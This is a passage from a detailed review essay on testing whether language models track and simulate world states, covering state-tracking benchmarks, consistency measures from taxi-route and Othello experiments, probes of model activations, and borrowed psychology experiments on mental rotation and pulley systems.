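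Instructing the model to write out its reasoning raised its HandSwap score after three swaps from 38 to 86 per cent. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on all three tasks with or without this instruction. However, the length of its replies correlated with the number of events almost as strongly without the instruction (0.85) as with it (0.91), which suggests that it wrote out its reasoning even when not told to. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can do these tasks without written reasoning.

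Rezaee and colleagues compared the models with a "stateless" program that ignores every event and answers from the opening description. Their average scores on LinearWorld over three to ten swaps were just under 50 per cent for the program and 47 per cent for GPT-3.5 without reasoning instructions. Guessing between "left" and "right" would score about the same, so the similar scores don't show that GPT-3.5 was ignoring the events.

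Questions that the stateless program always gets wrong are more informative. The researchers asked such questions about a line of five people, where two people chosen at random often keep their original order. Averaged over one to ten swaps, Llama 3 70B scored 69 per cent on random pairs but only 57 per cent on pairs whose order had changed, so it probably relied partly on the opening description. With reasoning text, the scores were 93 and 91 per cent. A model that somehow learned always to reverse the opening order would still get every question about a changed pair right without tracking the swaps.

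Rezaee and colleagues then replaced the swaps with moves of a given distance, such as "moves 7 to the right". Llama 3 70B, again without instructions to reason, scored 51 per cent on swaps and 95 per cent on moves, averaged over one to ten events with three people. Its replies also grew somewhat longer with more events, so it may have written out some of the working unasked. It did better on moves even though tracking them requires arithmetic and tracking swaps does not.

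The written answers suggest an explanation. In one example, person A starts at position 1 and moves right by 7, 4, 5 and 2, with other people's moves in between. The model collects A's moves, adds them to the starting position to get 19, and then does the same for the next person. It never works out where everyone was partway through. This method is valid because the moves don't interfere with one another and their order doesn't matter. Mixtral, another of the models, tried something similar with swaps. It counted how often A had swapped with B and with C, and drew the wrong conclusion from the counts. Counting fails because a swap sends A to wherever the other person is standing at that moment.

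The researchers also tried larger numbers, which the models were less likely to have memorized sums for. With five people, Llama 3 70B's score fell only from 95 to 92 per cent. As they point out, a model can get a large sum wrong and still put two people in the right order, so this result doesn't show that the model calculates exactly either.

### Worlds whose rules the model must discover

In all these tasks, the model has the rules from the start, because they are either stated in the text or everyday rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest, in which the model has to discover the rules. It first explores a small world with no goal or score, and can restart it at any time. Then it has to act in an altered version of that world or pursue a goal there.

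The researchers built 43 such worlds out of coloured grids, which language models receive as lists of colour words. Some imitate plant growth or sandcastles, and others are strategy games. Each world has three tasks. In the first, the model is given a sequence of grids with parts hidden and chooses from six options what belongs in the last grid. In the second, a rule changes partway through, and the model must report when. In the third, the model must plan how to bring part of the grid into a target pattern.

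A model that explores without a goal can't use a shortcut available in ordinary games, which is to learn which actions bring a reward without learning how the world works. But the model knows which type of task is coming while it explores, so it could collect only the facts that this type needs. Passing one type of task would then be little evidence of how well it would do on the other two.

Warrier and colleagues tested five reasoning models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than all five on each of the three tasks. The human score is a demanding standard, though, because it is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, drawn from a pool of 517 participants, whereas each model had a single attempt.

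A model could fail here for several reasons. It might never have made the observation that reveals a rule. People restarted all 43 worlds at least once, apparently to test their ideas about them, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of them. The model might also have kept using a rule that no longer applied. In the hidden-grid task, models sometimes recognized that their observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still used those rules to make predictions. A model that does this may be simulating faithfully with the wrong transition rule. Testers therefore have to give the model the rules if they want to measure how well it simulates with them.

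### Long series with the rules supplied

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a grid of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions, explicit rules, and a series of up to 64 events. The model must return the final value of every cell. The events include eight families of operations, such as reflecting part of the grid, growing a region by one layer, and sliding objects until something blocks them. Between these operations, other events change single cells. For example, one might place an obstacle in an object's path, so that the object's next slide ends after one cell. An event's effect therefore depends on the state left by earlier events.

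Six models took the test with reasoning but without tools, using up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. All six reproduced the opening grid almost perfectly when there were no events, so they could read the format. The table shows their results on longer series of events, out of 192 grids at each length.

| Model | Whole grid right after 1 event | Whole grid right after 16 events | Valid grids returned after 64 events | Cells right in those grids | Cells right by copying the opening grid |
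|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 45% | 191 | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71% | 32% | 58 | 90.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% | 151 | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 4% | 148 | 62.4% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 9% | 138 | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 6% | 137 | 52.4% | 50.9% |

Copying the opening grid never gives a completely correct grid once any event has occurred. Xu and colleagues also ran a program that applied every single-cell change but only the main operations in the second half of the series. After 64 events it got three of the 192 grids right, so a model can't do well by attending only to the end of the text.

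GPT-5.6 Sol got 13 per cent of whole grids right after 64 events. It would be easy to read the drop from 95 to 13 per cent as a sign that the model never simulated anything, but an imperfect simulator would show much the same drop. If a model applies each event correctly with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, the chance of a fully correct grid after *T* events is

*p*^*T*

The score after one event puts *p* at about 0.953. This predicts scores of 46 per cent after 16 events and 5 per cent after 64; the actual scores were 45 and 13 per cent. The close agreement at 16 may be partly luck. For Claude 5 Sonnet, the same formula predicts less than 1 per cent after 16 events, but the model scored 32 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated on certain grids or rules. Still, the calculation shows that a steep decline is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it.

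Difficulty also varies a lot between rules. On series of 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 79 of 96 grids right when the main operation gave a connected region a new value, but only 17 of 96 when it grew or eroded a region by one layer. Some failures have little to do with tracking. Xu and colleagues count a missing or badly formatted grid as a failure, and Claude 5 Sonnet returned a valid grid for fewer than a third of the 64-event series. Its valid grids had about 90 per cent of their cells right, though these may have been the easier ones.

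Every model sometimes got a later point in a series right even though it had got an earlier point wrong. This can happen even if a model simulates the environment and carries its mistakes forward. The researchers asked about each point in a separate request, so a new attempt could avoid the earlier mistake. A later event can also overwrite the cells where the mistake was.

### Whether enough changes leave only simulation

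A defender of behavioural tests could reply that each change to the task excludes some shortcuts, so no single change needs to be decisive. To pass under every change, a model relying on shortcuts would need a separate one for each case, or one so general that it amounts to simulation. If the changes are varied enough, they can also catch shortcuts the tester didn't anticipate.

Variety helps when the changes interfere with different procedures. Llama 3 70B looked competent on moves of a given distance but did no better than a coin toss on swaps, so a test with only one of these would have been misleading. But many changes alone aren't enough. Drożdż and Heilbron varied the words, the number of objects, the number of places and the object in question, and the last-mention rule still works in all the examples. Testers need to choose changes because they break different procedures, so they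 still face part of the problem of thinking of those procedures first.

Parallel combination and a careful enough form of retrieval give the same answers as simulation, so varying the stories is not enough to tell them apart. A story can do that only if it is long or complicated enough to make one method fail before another.

The defence looks strongest for Grid-Bench. After 16 events, under rules whose effects depend on the current state, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's grids were right in all of roughly 250 cells. A procedure could work backwards from the final grid one cell at a time, but for many of the rules it would also have to reconstruct the earlier values of neighbouring cells. It is hard to describe a method that succeeds this often without computing many of the intermediate states.

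The models may be tracking the grid in their written reasoning, since a model allowed 128,000 tokens can write down the grid after each event and read it back. Xu and colleagues did not test the models with reasoning switched off, and they note that final grids alone do not show how a model carried out the events. The high scores without reasoning text come from easier tests, such as the stories about tidying a room, where looking up the last mention would be enough.

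## Tests of whether a model's answers fit one consistent world

Testers can rely less on guessing which shortcuts a model uses if they compare its answers with one another. Suppose one story moves the apple straight to Box 1, while another moves it to Box 3 and then to Box 1. Both stories end in the same state, so the same things can happen next in both. A model that gives different answers about what can happen next is not answering reliably from the state.

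*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two measures based on this idea for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules.

### Histories and their continuations

A history is the series of events so far, and a continuation is any series of events that could come next. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, says that two histories ending in the same state allow exactly the same continuations, while if they end in different states, at least one continuation is possible after one history but not the other. The second claim assumes that the description of the world has no redundant states, such as the two extra states in the device that counts a coin's turns from zero to three.

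Checking that a model's next move is legal isn't enough, because it can take a long sequence of moves to tell two states apart. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

### A network of four junctions

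An example map has four junctions, A to D, joined by one-way streets. One street runs east from A to B, one southeast from A to C, one south from B to C, and one south from C to D. No street leaves D, and all rides start at A.

Suppose a model has no map and only follows a rule of leaving A by either street, then going south until the ride has three moves. There are six possible histories, counting the empty one. The rule allows an illegal move after only one of them (southeast, south), because that ride is already at D. Comparing histories with each other reveals more than checking each one for illegal moves.

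| History | Junction reached | Continuations the streets allow | Continuations the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | B | South; south, south | South; south, south |
| Southeast | C | South | South; south, south |
| East, south | C | South | South |

The first two histories show a failure of distinction, because they reach different junctions but the rule allows the same continuations after both. The last two show a failure of compression, because they both reach C but the rule allows different continuations after them.

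To turn these failures into scores, let *W*(*q*) be the set of continuations that the world allows from state *q*, and *M*(*s*) the set that the model accepts after history *s*. The boundary ∂*W* between states *q*₁ and *q*₂ contains each continuation that is possible from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and that becomes possible from both if its last move is dropped. The model's boundary ∂*M* between histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ has the same definition, with *M* in place of *W*. Then

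recall = |∂*W* ∩ (*M*(*s*₁) \ *M*(*s*₂))| / |∂*W*|

precision = |∂*M* ∩ (*W*(*q*₁) \ *W*(*q*₂))| / |∂*M*|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues report both for pairs of histories that end in different states, calling them distinction recall and distinction precision. Pairs that end in the same state have no real differences to reproduce, so their compression score is precision alone. It is 1 if the model doesn't distinguish between the two histories and 0 if it does.

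The three-move rule scores 0 for compression at C. Its distinction recall for B and C is also 0, because it misses the only real difference between them: a ride can go south twice from B but not from C. A model that caught this difference but also accepted a non-existent street east from B would have a recall of 1 and a precision of ½.

A language model gives every token some probability, so the scores depend on what counts as accepting a continuation. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted only if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

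### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used records of New York taxi rides and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a ride's origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions and an end marker. One set of texts used the shortest routes. A second used routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on each set, so the models had no training data other than these texts.

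All three models did very well on ordinary tests but worse on the new measures. On the ordinary tests, their most probable next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their rides were valid from start to finish, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest.

| Training routes | Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
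|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The detours imitate blocked streets, but the map itself stays the same. At each turn, with the stated probability, the software replaced the model's choice with another legal turn, chosen at random, that still left a route to the destination. Replacing one turn in 100 cut the shortest-paths model's valid rides from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training texts contained only rides that followed the best route, so a single forced turn produced a history unlike any in its training data. The random-walk model was trained on many wandering rides and performed much better, though only 51 per cent of its rides were valid when the software forced the least probable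 legal turn three-quarters of the time.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's rides. They generated 6,400 rides between randomly chosen points, which are harder than the rides in the ordinary tests. Their algorithm used the real streets wherever a ride fitted them. Where a ride took an impossible turn, the algorithm added whichever street made the largest number of the following turns legal. The map from the random-walk model has streets labelled northwest that head east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. As a control, the researchers put random errors into genuine routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that occasional errors in reading out a correct map could not explain the result.

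This model's compression score of 0.50 means that it failed half the trials, not that half the map is missing. In each trial, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the pair of histories failed if any move in those continuations fell below the threshold after the other history. If the continuations averaged 40 moves, each trial would check 1,200 moves, and a model would fail half the trials if only about one move in 1,700 fell below the threshold.

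The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the random-walk model's compression score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then accepted almost anything. No threshold made all the scores perfect, but the random-walk model looks like a good approximation at some thresholds. The other two models scored poorly at every threshold.

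### Board games and seating puzzles

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that predict the next move, one trained on championship games and the other on games of random legal moves. Earlier tests had shown little difference between them. On the compression test, the championship model scored 0.00 and the random-game model 0.98. With one move in ten replaced at random, the championship model produced valid games 5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game model. So a transformer can pass these tests almost perfectly when its training data covers the possible states widely enough, but expert games and shortest routes cover only a narrow part of them.

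Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold is arbitrary and propose a test without one. They trained 24 models on chess games and had a program play white against them. The program always chooses the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. One model, trained on ten million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against random opponents and 97 per cent against this program. None of the 24 models proved free of illegal moves. A single illegal move proves that a model has not learned the rules perfectly, but a program good enough at finding errors would also draw an illegal move from a model that is nearly right everywhere.

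The 2024 study tested general language models only on seating puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and statements narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "Cara is in seat 3" and "Ann is in seat 1". A model should therefore give the same answer after either pair when asked whether a further statement could be true.

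GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The other models, which also date from 2024 or earlier, solved between 77 and 98 per cent of the puzzles and scored from 0.08 to 0.53. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 0.40, but they report 0.53 for the larger Qwen 1.5 model.) Here too, a single disagreement across five further statements counts as failure. If GPT-4's disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would correspond to agreement on about 73 per cent of individual statements, which is still poor given that it solved every complete puzzle. The models could write out their reasoning before each verdict, so the inconsistency may lie in that reasoning and reveals little about a single forward pass.

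### What a model learns from a few examples

How a model adapts to a new task may also indicate what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when many fit the data. Despite its name, this probe doesn't read a model's activations.

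For a world with finitely many states, the researchers arbitrarily label each state 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on 100 labelled histories and record its predictions for other histories. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with new labels. If the model generalizes from the state, two histories that end in the same state should get the same prediction every time, and histories that end in different states should often get different predictions. Each of these two properties has its own score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

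A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing states, while the same network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this test, training on the games gave the network no bias towards the board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained models were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Different boards often allow the same moves, just as B and C in the toy network both allow only south. The predictions fit this explanation, since the models separated two boards less well when the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

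### Planets and the force of gravity

The same paper also describes a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as the coordinates of its planets at regular intervals. The model predicted orbits in unseen systems very accurately. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

In Newton's account, the next position follows from a state made up of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe found little sign of this state. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force between each planet and its sun, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. Newton's law is

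*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had the true state and copied from the most similar examples. There the search recovered Newton's law all five times, so it was capable of finding the law.

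These formulas more likely mean that the search found no good pattern in poor predictions than that the model had learned strange laws of gravity. The first formula doesn't include distance, and its value never varies by more than a factor of two, while the true force between the same two masses varies by a factor of nearly 20,000 across the orbit sizes in the training data. Under either explanation, the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task.

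In a small extra experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten force values, and asked for the missing force values. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, so a model that could calculate the forces might still fail because it didn't recognize what the numbers were.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals what was there

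Fine-tuning changes the network, so a score after fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the original model. The training could build structure that the original model lacked. It could also leave existing structure unused, because activations contain much besides the state, and an arbitrary set of labels might be easier to fit using something else, such as the last move.

The Othello results give some reason to worry about the second possibility. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to predict meaningful properties of the board, such as which player has more tiles. On that task, the transformer trained on Othello reached 96 per cent, against 75 per cent for the untrained one, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board that the arbitrary labels did not reveal. The researchers point out that models with better probe scores also did better on these tasks, but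 they compared only five kinds of network.

The amount of fine-tuning also changes the scores. The Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing states after fine-tuning on ten labelled examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 after fine-tuning on 500. Comparisons between models fine-tuned in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single score. A low score still shows that the model won't readily use the state on a new task of that kind, which matters to anyone adapting it.

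### A missing map or a lost position

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the taxi experiment. The researchers found a faithful map in the activations of the random-walk model. Each intersection had its own activation pattern. By comparing activations with these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

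The model also used the patterns to choose turns. The researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for an intersection next to the goal. For 94 per cent of intersections, the model then chose the turn that would reach the goal from there in more than half of the trials. To test how the model represented streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, supplied a turn, and checked which pattern grew most. For 77 per cent of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most.

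Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the model losing its position on the map. Rides in the training data typically began nine moves from their destination, while those used to draw the map began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the current intersection becomes faint. Patterns for different intersections overlap, so a wrong one can take over, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This also weakens the control in the 2024 experiment, in which random errors in correct routes still produced a fairly good map, because the errors of a model that has lost its position aren't random.

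The same problem affects the compression score. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the correct shared intersection. The disagreements arose later, as the continuations moved into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for goals up to four moves away to 0.17 for goals more than 60 moves away. The test was meant to show whether a model recognizes two histories as equivalent, but it also measured how long the model could keep track of its position afterwards.

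Strengthening the correct position signal throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on rides with detours from 63 to 72 per cent. These improvements leave much of the problem unsolved, so either the method of strengthening is crude or something else also goes wrong.

The reply's method reliably identified only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in the other two models, trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, which agrees with their low scores in 2024. The random-walk model is better described as having an accurate map but unreliable tracking. Its patterns also cluster by legal moves, as the Othello predictions did, but individual intersections can still be identified from them. A model can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent each state separately.

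### Consistency without simulation

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the result of the orbit experiment to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. The released model had only partly learned which bins were close together.

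Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits, giving them the coordinates as numbers and adding noise to make the models more robust. The information they could read from a model's activations depended on how many past positions the model could use. With only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but they could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The models that used more past positions also predicted more accurately.

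This reply is less direct than the one about taxis, because Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their models. The force in their simulations also depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. Even if a quantity can be read from the network, it may play no part in the prediction. But the result suggests another explanation for the original failure. The model may have learned a correct description of orbits other than Newton's. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before anyone had a law of gravity, and a model that fits an ellipse can find a planet's future position without calculating the positions in between. Its answers would fit one consistent world, even though it would not be simulating the orbit in the strict sense.

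The 2024 measures also cannot establish whether a model simulates. Any procedure that accepts the right continuations scores 1.00, even if it doesn't simulate, and a simulator that occasionally loses track of the current state can score 0.50.

The random-walk taxi model's activations provided evidence that its scores could not. Beckmann and colleagues erased information about the taxi's earlier positions and then tried to read its current position. On rides of about 30 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent, but only to 99.0 per cent when they erased information about the earlier turns instead. The model therefore works out where the taxi is mainly from its earlier positions, as a simulator would, rather than by adding up the turns. It uses more than the most recent earlier position, since accuracy was 60 per cent when only that one was kept and 92 per cent when the last six were.

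## Experiments borrowed from the psychology of mental simulation

Psychologists have long asked whether people solve some problems by simulating them. In the 1970s they had no data comparable to a record of a model's activations, and correct answers could not show whether a person had simulated the problem, just as they cannot for a model. So psychologists looked for side effects of simulation in how long people took to answer and which questions they got wrong.

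### Turning a shape in the mind

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published the best-known of these experiments in 1971, in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. They showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from ten cubes and asked whether both drawings depicted the same shape. In matching pairs, the second drawing showed the object rotated by up to 180 degrees. The time people took to answer "same" rose linearly with the angle, from about one second with no rotation to four seconds or more at 180 degrees.

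If people had compared the objects by listing each one's features (three cubes, a right turn, two more cubes), the angle between the objects should not have affected response time. The straight-line relationship between angle and response time fits a process that turns the shape through the angles in between, computing each orientation from the one before, which would be simulation in the strict sense. Lynn Cooper tested this more directly in 1976 by interrupting people while they imagined a shape turning. They responded fastest when the test shape appeared at the angle their imagined shape should have reached by then.

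Mental rotation need not be smooth. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network that rotates objects in discrete steps, and offers an explanation of why people's response times increase linearly with the angle. The model can't directly explain why people take longer at 180 degrees than at 120, because it usually needs only one step for either.

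### Following a rope through its pulleys

In *Mental Animation* (1992), Mary Hegarty showed people a diagram of a pulley system and asked them to judge statements about how one part would move when somebody pulled the rope, for example that the lower pulley would turn clockwise. They took longer and made more errors when the part was further along the causal chain from the pulled end. Hegarty also tracked their eyes and found that they looked at the part in question and the parts before it in the chain, but much less at the parts after it.

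This suggests that people work out the motion of one part, use it to work out the next, and stop when they have the answer, rather than imagining the whole machine moving at once. A chain of verbal rules, such as "the rope moves left over this pulley, so the pulley turns anticlockwise", would produce the same pattern, though such a chain is hard to tell from a simulation.

People also switch methods. In a 1996 study, Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people to predict which way the last gear in a chain would turn. People often began by tracing each gear's motion with their hands. After a few problems, many noticed that every second gear turns the same way, and from then on they checked whether the number of gears was odd or even. So a person may simulate the gears on the first problem but not on the tenth, and the same could be true of a model.

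### Pylyshyn's objection

In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), Zenon Pylyshyn made the strongest criticism of this use of response times. One of the experiments he criticized was by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues. People memorized a map of an invented island, imagined a speck moving from one landmark to another, and pressed a button when it arrived. They took longer to press the button when the landmarks were farther apart on the map.

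Pylyshyn argued that people understood this task as a request to act out what they would see if a real speck crossed a real map. In his view, they wait longer before pressing for longer trips because they know such trips take more time. The timing would then come from their beliefs about the world, which he called tacit knowledge, and so can't show whether the mind has to pass through the points in between. He reported that when people had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another on the same kind of imagined map, distance no longer affected their times. His objection is more specific than Anderson's argument that a rival theory can always match the data, because Pylyshyn identified a process that people might use.

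One reply was to stop asking people to imagine movement. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed to a place where a dot had been. Nobody mentioned scanning or travel, and people had no reason to delay, but they still took longer when the dot was further from the arrow. But Margaret Intons-Peterson (1983) found that experimenters' expectations could influence the results of imagery experiments, so at least some of the earlier timings probably reflected what people thought the experimenter wanted.

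Hegarty's results are harder to explain by tacit knowledge of timing. In a real pulley system, all the parts start moving at almost the same time, so people who reproduced the timing of the real event would answer equally quickly about every pulley. Beliefs about duration also wouldn't explain why participants made more errors about pulleys further along the rope.

### Pulley systems written as drawing code

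In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave language models pulley problems from this research. The models received each diagram only as TikZ code, which specifies the ropes, pulleys and weights. In the first study, the models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift the load. An advantage of 2, for example, halves the force.

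A model could find a pulley system's mechanical advantage by simulating a pull on the rope and comparing the length pulled with how far the load rises. For simple systems, it could also get the right answer by counting the stretches of rope that hold up the load, without simulating any motion. Even perfect scores would therefore not have shown which method the model used.

Four models from 2023 and 2024 estimated the advantage in 810 diagrams, five times each, and were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time. Always giving the same answer would have been right 20 per cent of the time, because the true values from 1 to 5 were equally common. The models' estimates still tended to rise with the true value. The true value accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in average estimates for GPT-4o, the best of the four, but only 4 per cent for a version of GPT-4 with vision.

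Robertson and Wolff had added pulleys that merely redirect the rope, so that the number of pulleys would not reveal the answer. Even so, that number was the strongest predictor of every model's estimates. With the number of pulleys and other features held constant, only GPT-4o gave higher estimates when the true mechanical advantage was higher, and this effect was less than a third as large as that of the pulley count. The models seem to have counted pulleys and adjusted a little. But they mostly ignored the height of the ceiling, the thickness of the rope and the unconnected parts that the researchers had scattered through the code, so the shortcut used some real information about the machine. The study didn't include a program that only counts pulleys, which would have shown how many answers this shortcut gets right.

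In the second study, models compared each of 30 working systems with a random arrangement of the same parts and judged which had the greater mechanical advantage. On average, they chose the working system 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Exact estimate (chance 20%) | Working system against jumble (chance 50%) | Working system against connected but useless one (chance 50%) |
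|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 80.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1% | 79.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 71.3% | 55.3% |

The 92 per cent for Claude 3 Opus is less impressive than it looks, because the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials. A model that always answered "right" would have scored 73 per cent. The other models had nearly equal numbers of left and right trials. Their explanations were often wrong even when their choices were correct. GPT-4, for example, justified one correct choice by saying that the system had more pulleys, when both had three.

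A model could pass this second test by detecting disorder in the coordinates. The third study therefore replaced the jumbles with systems in which all the parts were connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the load. The two models still available averaged 51 per cent. GPT-4o scored 55 per cent, just significantly above chance. But the researchers had shown every pair in both left–right orders, and its scores on the two orders were not correlated. If its above-chance score came from understanding some of the machines, it should have got those pairs right in both orders.

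Robertson and Wolff conclude that the language models use an internal model of the pulley system, but a brittle one. They think it distinguishes relevant parts from irrelevant ones and connected systems from scattered ones, but fails when the answer depends on exactly how the parts connect. This seems fair if "world model" means a rough static map. None of the three studies gives evidence that a language model simulated the pulleys moving. The prompts never mentioned that one of the systems might not work. A language model that assumed both lifted the load would have had little basis for choosing between two systems with equal numbers of pulleys, so the third result may partly reflect that assumption.

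The studies also used pulley systems like Hegarty's, but they didn't use her measurement. They asked for only one judgement per system, which can't show whether errors become more common further along the rope. Asking which way each pulley turns would test that.

### Pictures of machines and rotated letters

An earlier paper, *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024), tested 26 models that take images and text on 155 problems about pulleys, gears, levers, liquids, balance and motion. People did better than the models in all six areas. Larger models did better overall, but hardly at all on gears and liquids, where scores stayed near chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that gears and liquids need mental simulation, which the models may lack. They also suggest that a large model can answer pulley problems from familiar patterns, because these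 problems are common in teaching materials and combine only a few kinds of part.

This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The models averaged about 50 per cent on pulleys, compared with nearly 90 per cent for people, the largest gap reported in the study for any of the six areas. Failure on gears also doesn't show that the models can't simulate, because counting the gears is enough to find which way the last one turns, and the models may have misread the pictures.

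In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) repeated the rotation experiment with letter-like shapes. People took longer as the angle increased but lost only a little accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost much more. Across angles up to 90 degrees, model accuracy tended to fall as human response time rose (r = −0.88). Budny and colleagues infer that the models lack a way to process an image step by step. When OpenAI's o3 could use a tool to rotate the images, it was almost always right.

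However, falling accuracy is a poor substitute for rising response time. As in Grid-Bench, accuracy would fall both for an imperfect simulator and for a network that only recognizes letters close to their usual orientation.

### The number of layers a question needs

Shepard and Metzler's response-time measurement would fail if copied directly to a language model. In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard, so response time depends mainly on the hardware and the length of the text. However, the layer at which the answer stops changing within a forward pass can vary between questions.

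In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) applied the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a provisional prediction at each layer. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the model always prefers the correct answer to a chosen wrong one. It generally came later when the wrong answer was tempting, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. Adding measures of this kind to the model's final output also improved predictions of human behaviour, such as accuracy and response time.

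Work on reading finds a similar but fainter link. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) matched early layers to quick measures such as how long the eye rests on a word, and later layers to a slower task in which people choose the next word. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, gave each word a single depth. If *s*ᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer *i* (the negative logarithm of its provisional probability) and the network has *L* layers, the depth is

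*D* = Σ *v*ᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁| / Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁|, with *v*ᵢ = (*i* − ½)/*L*

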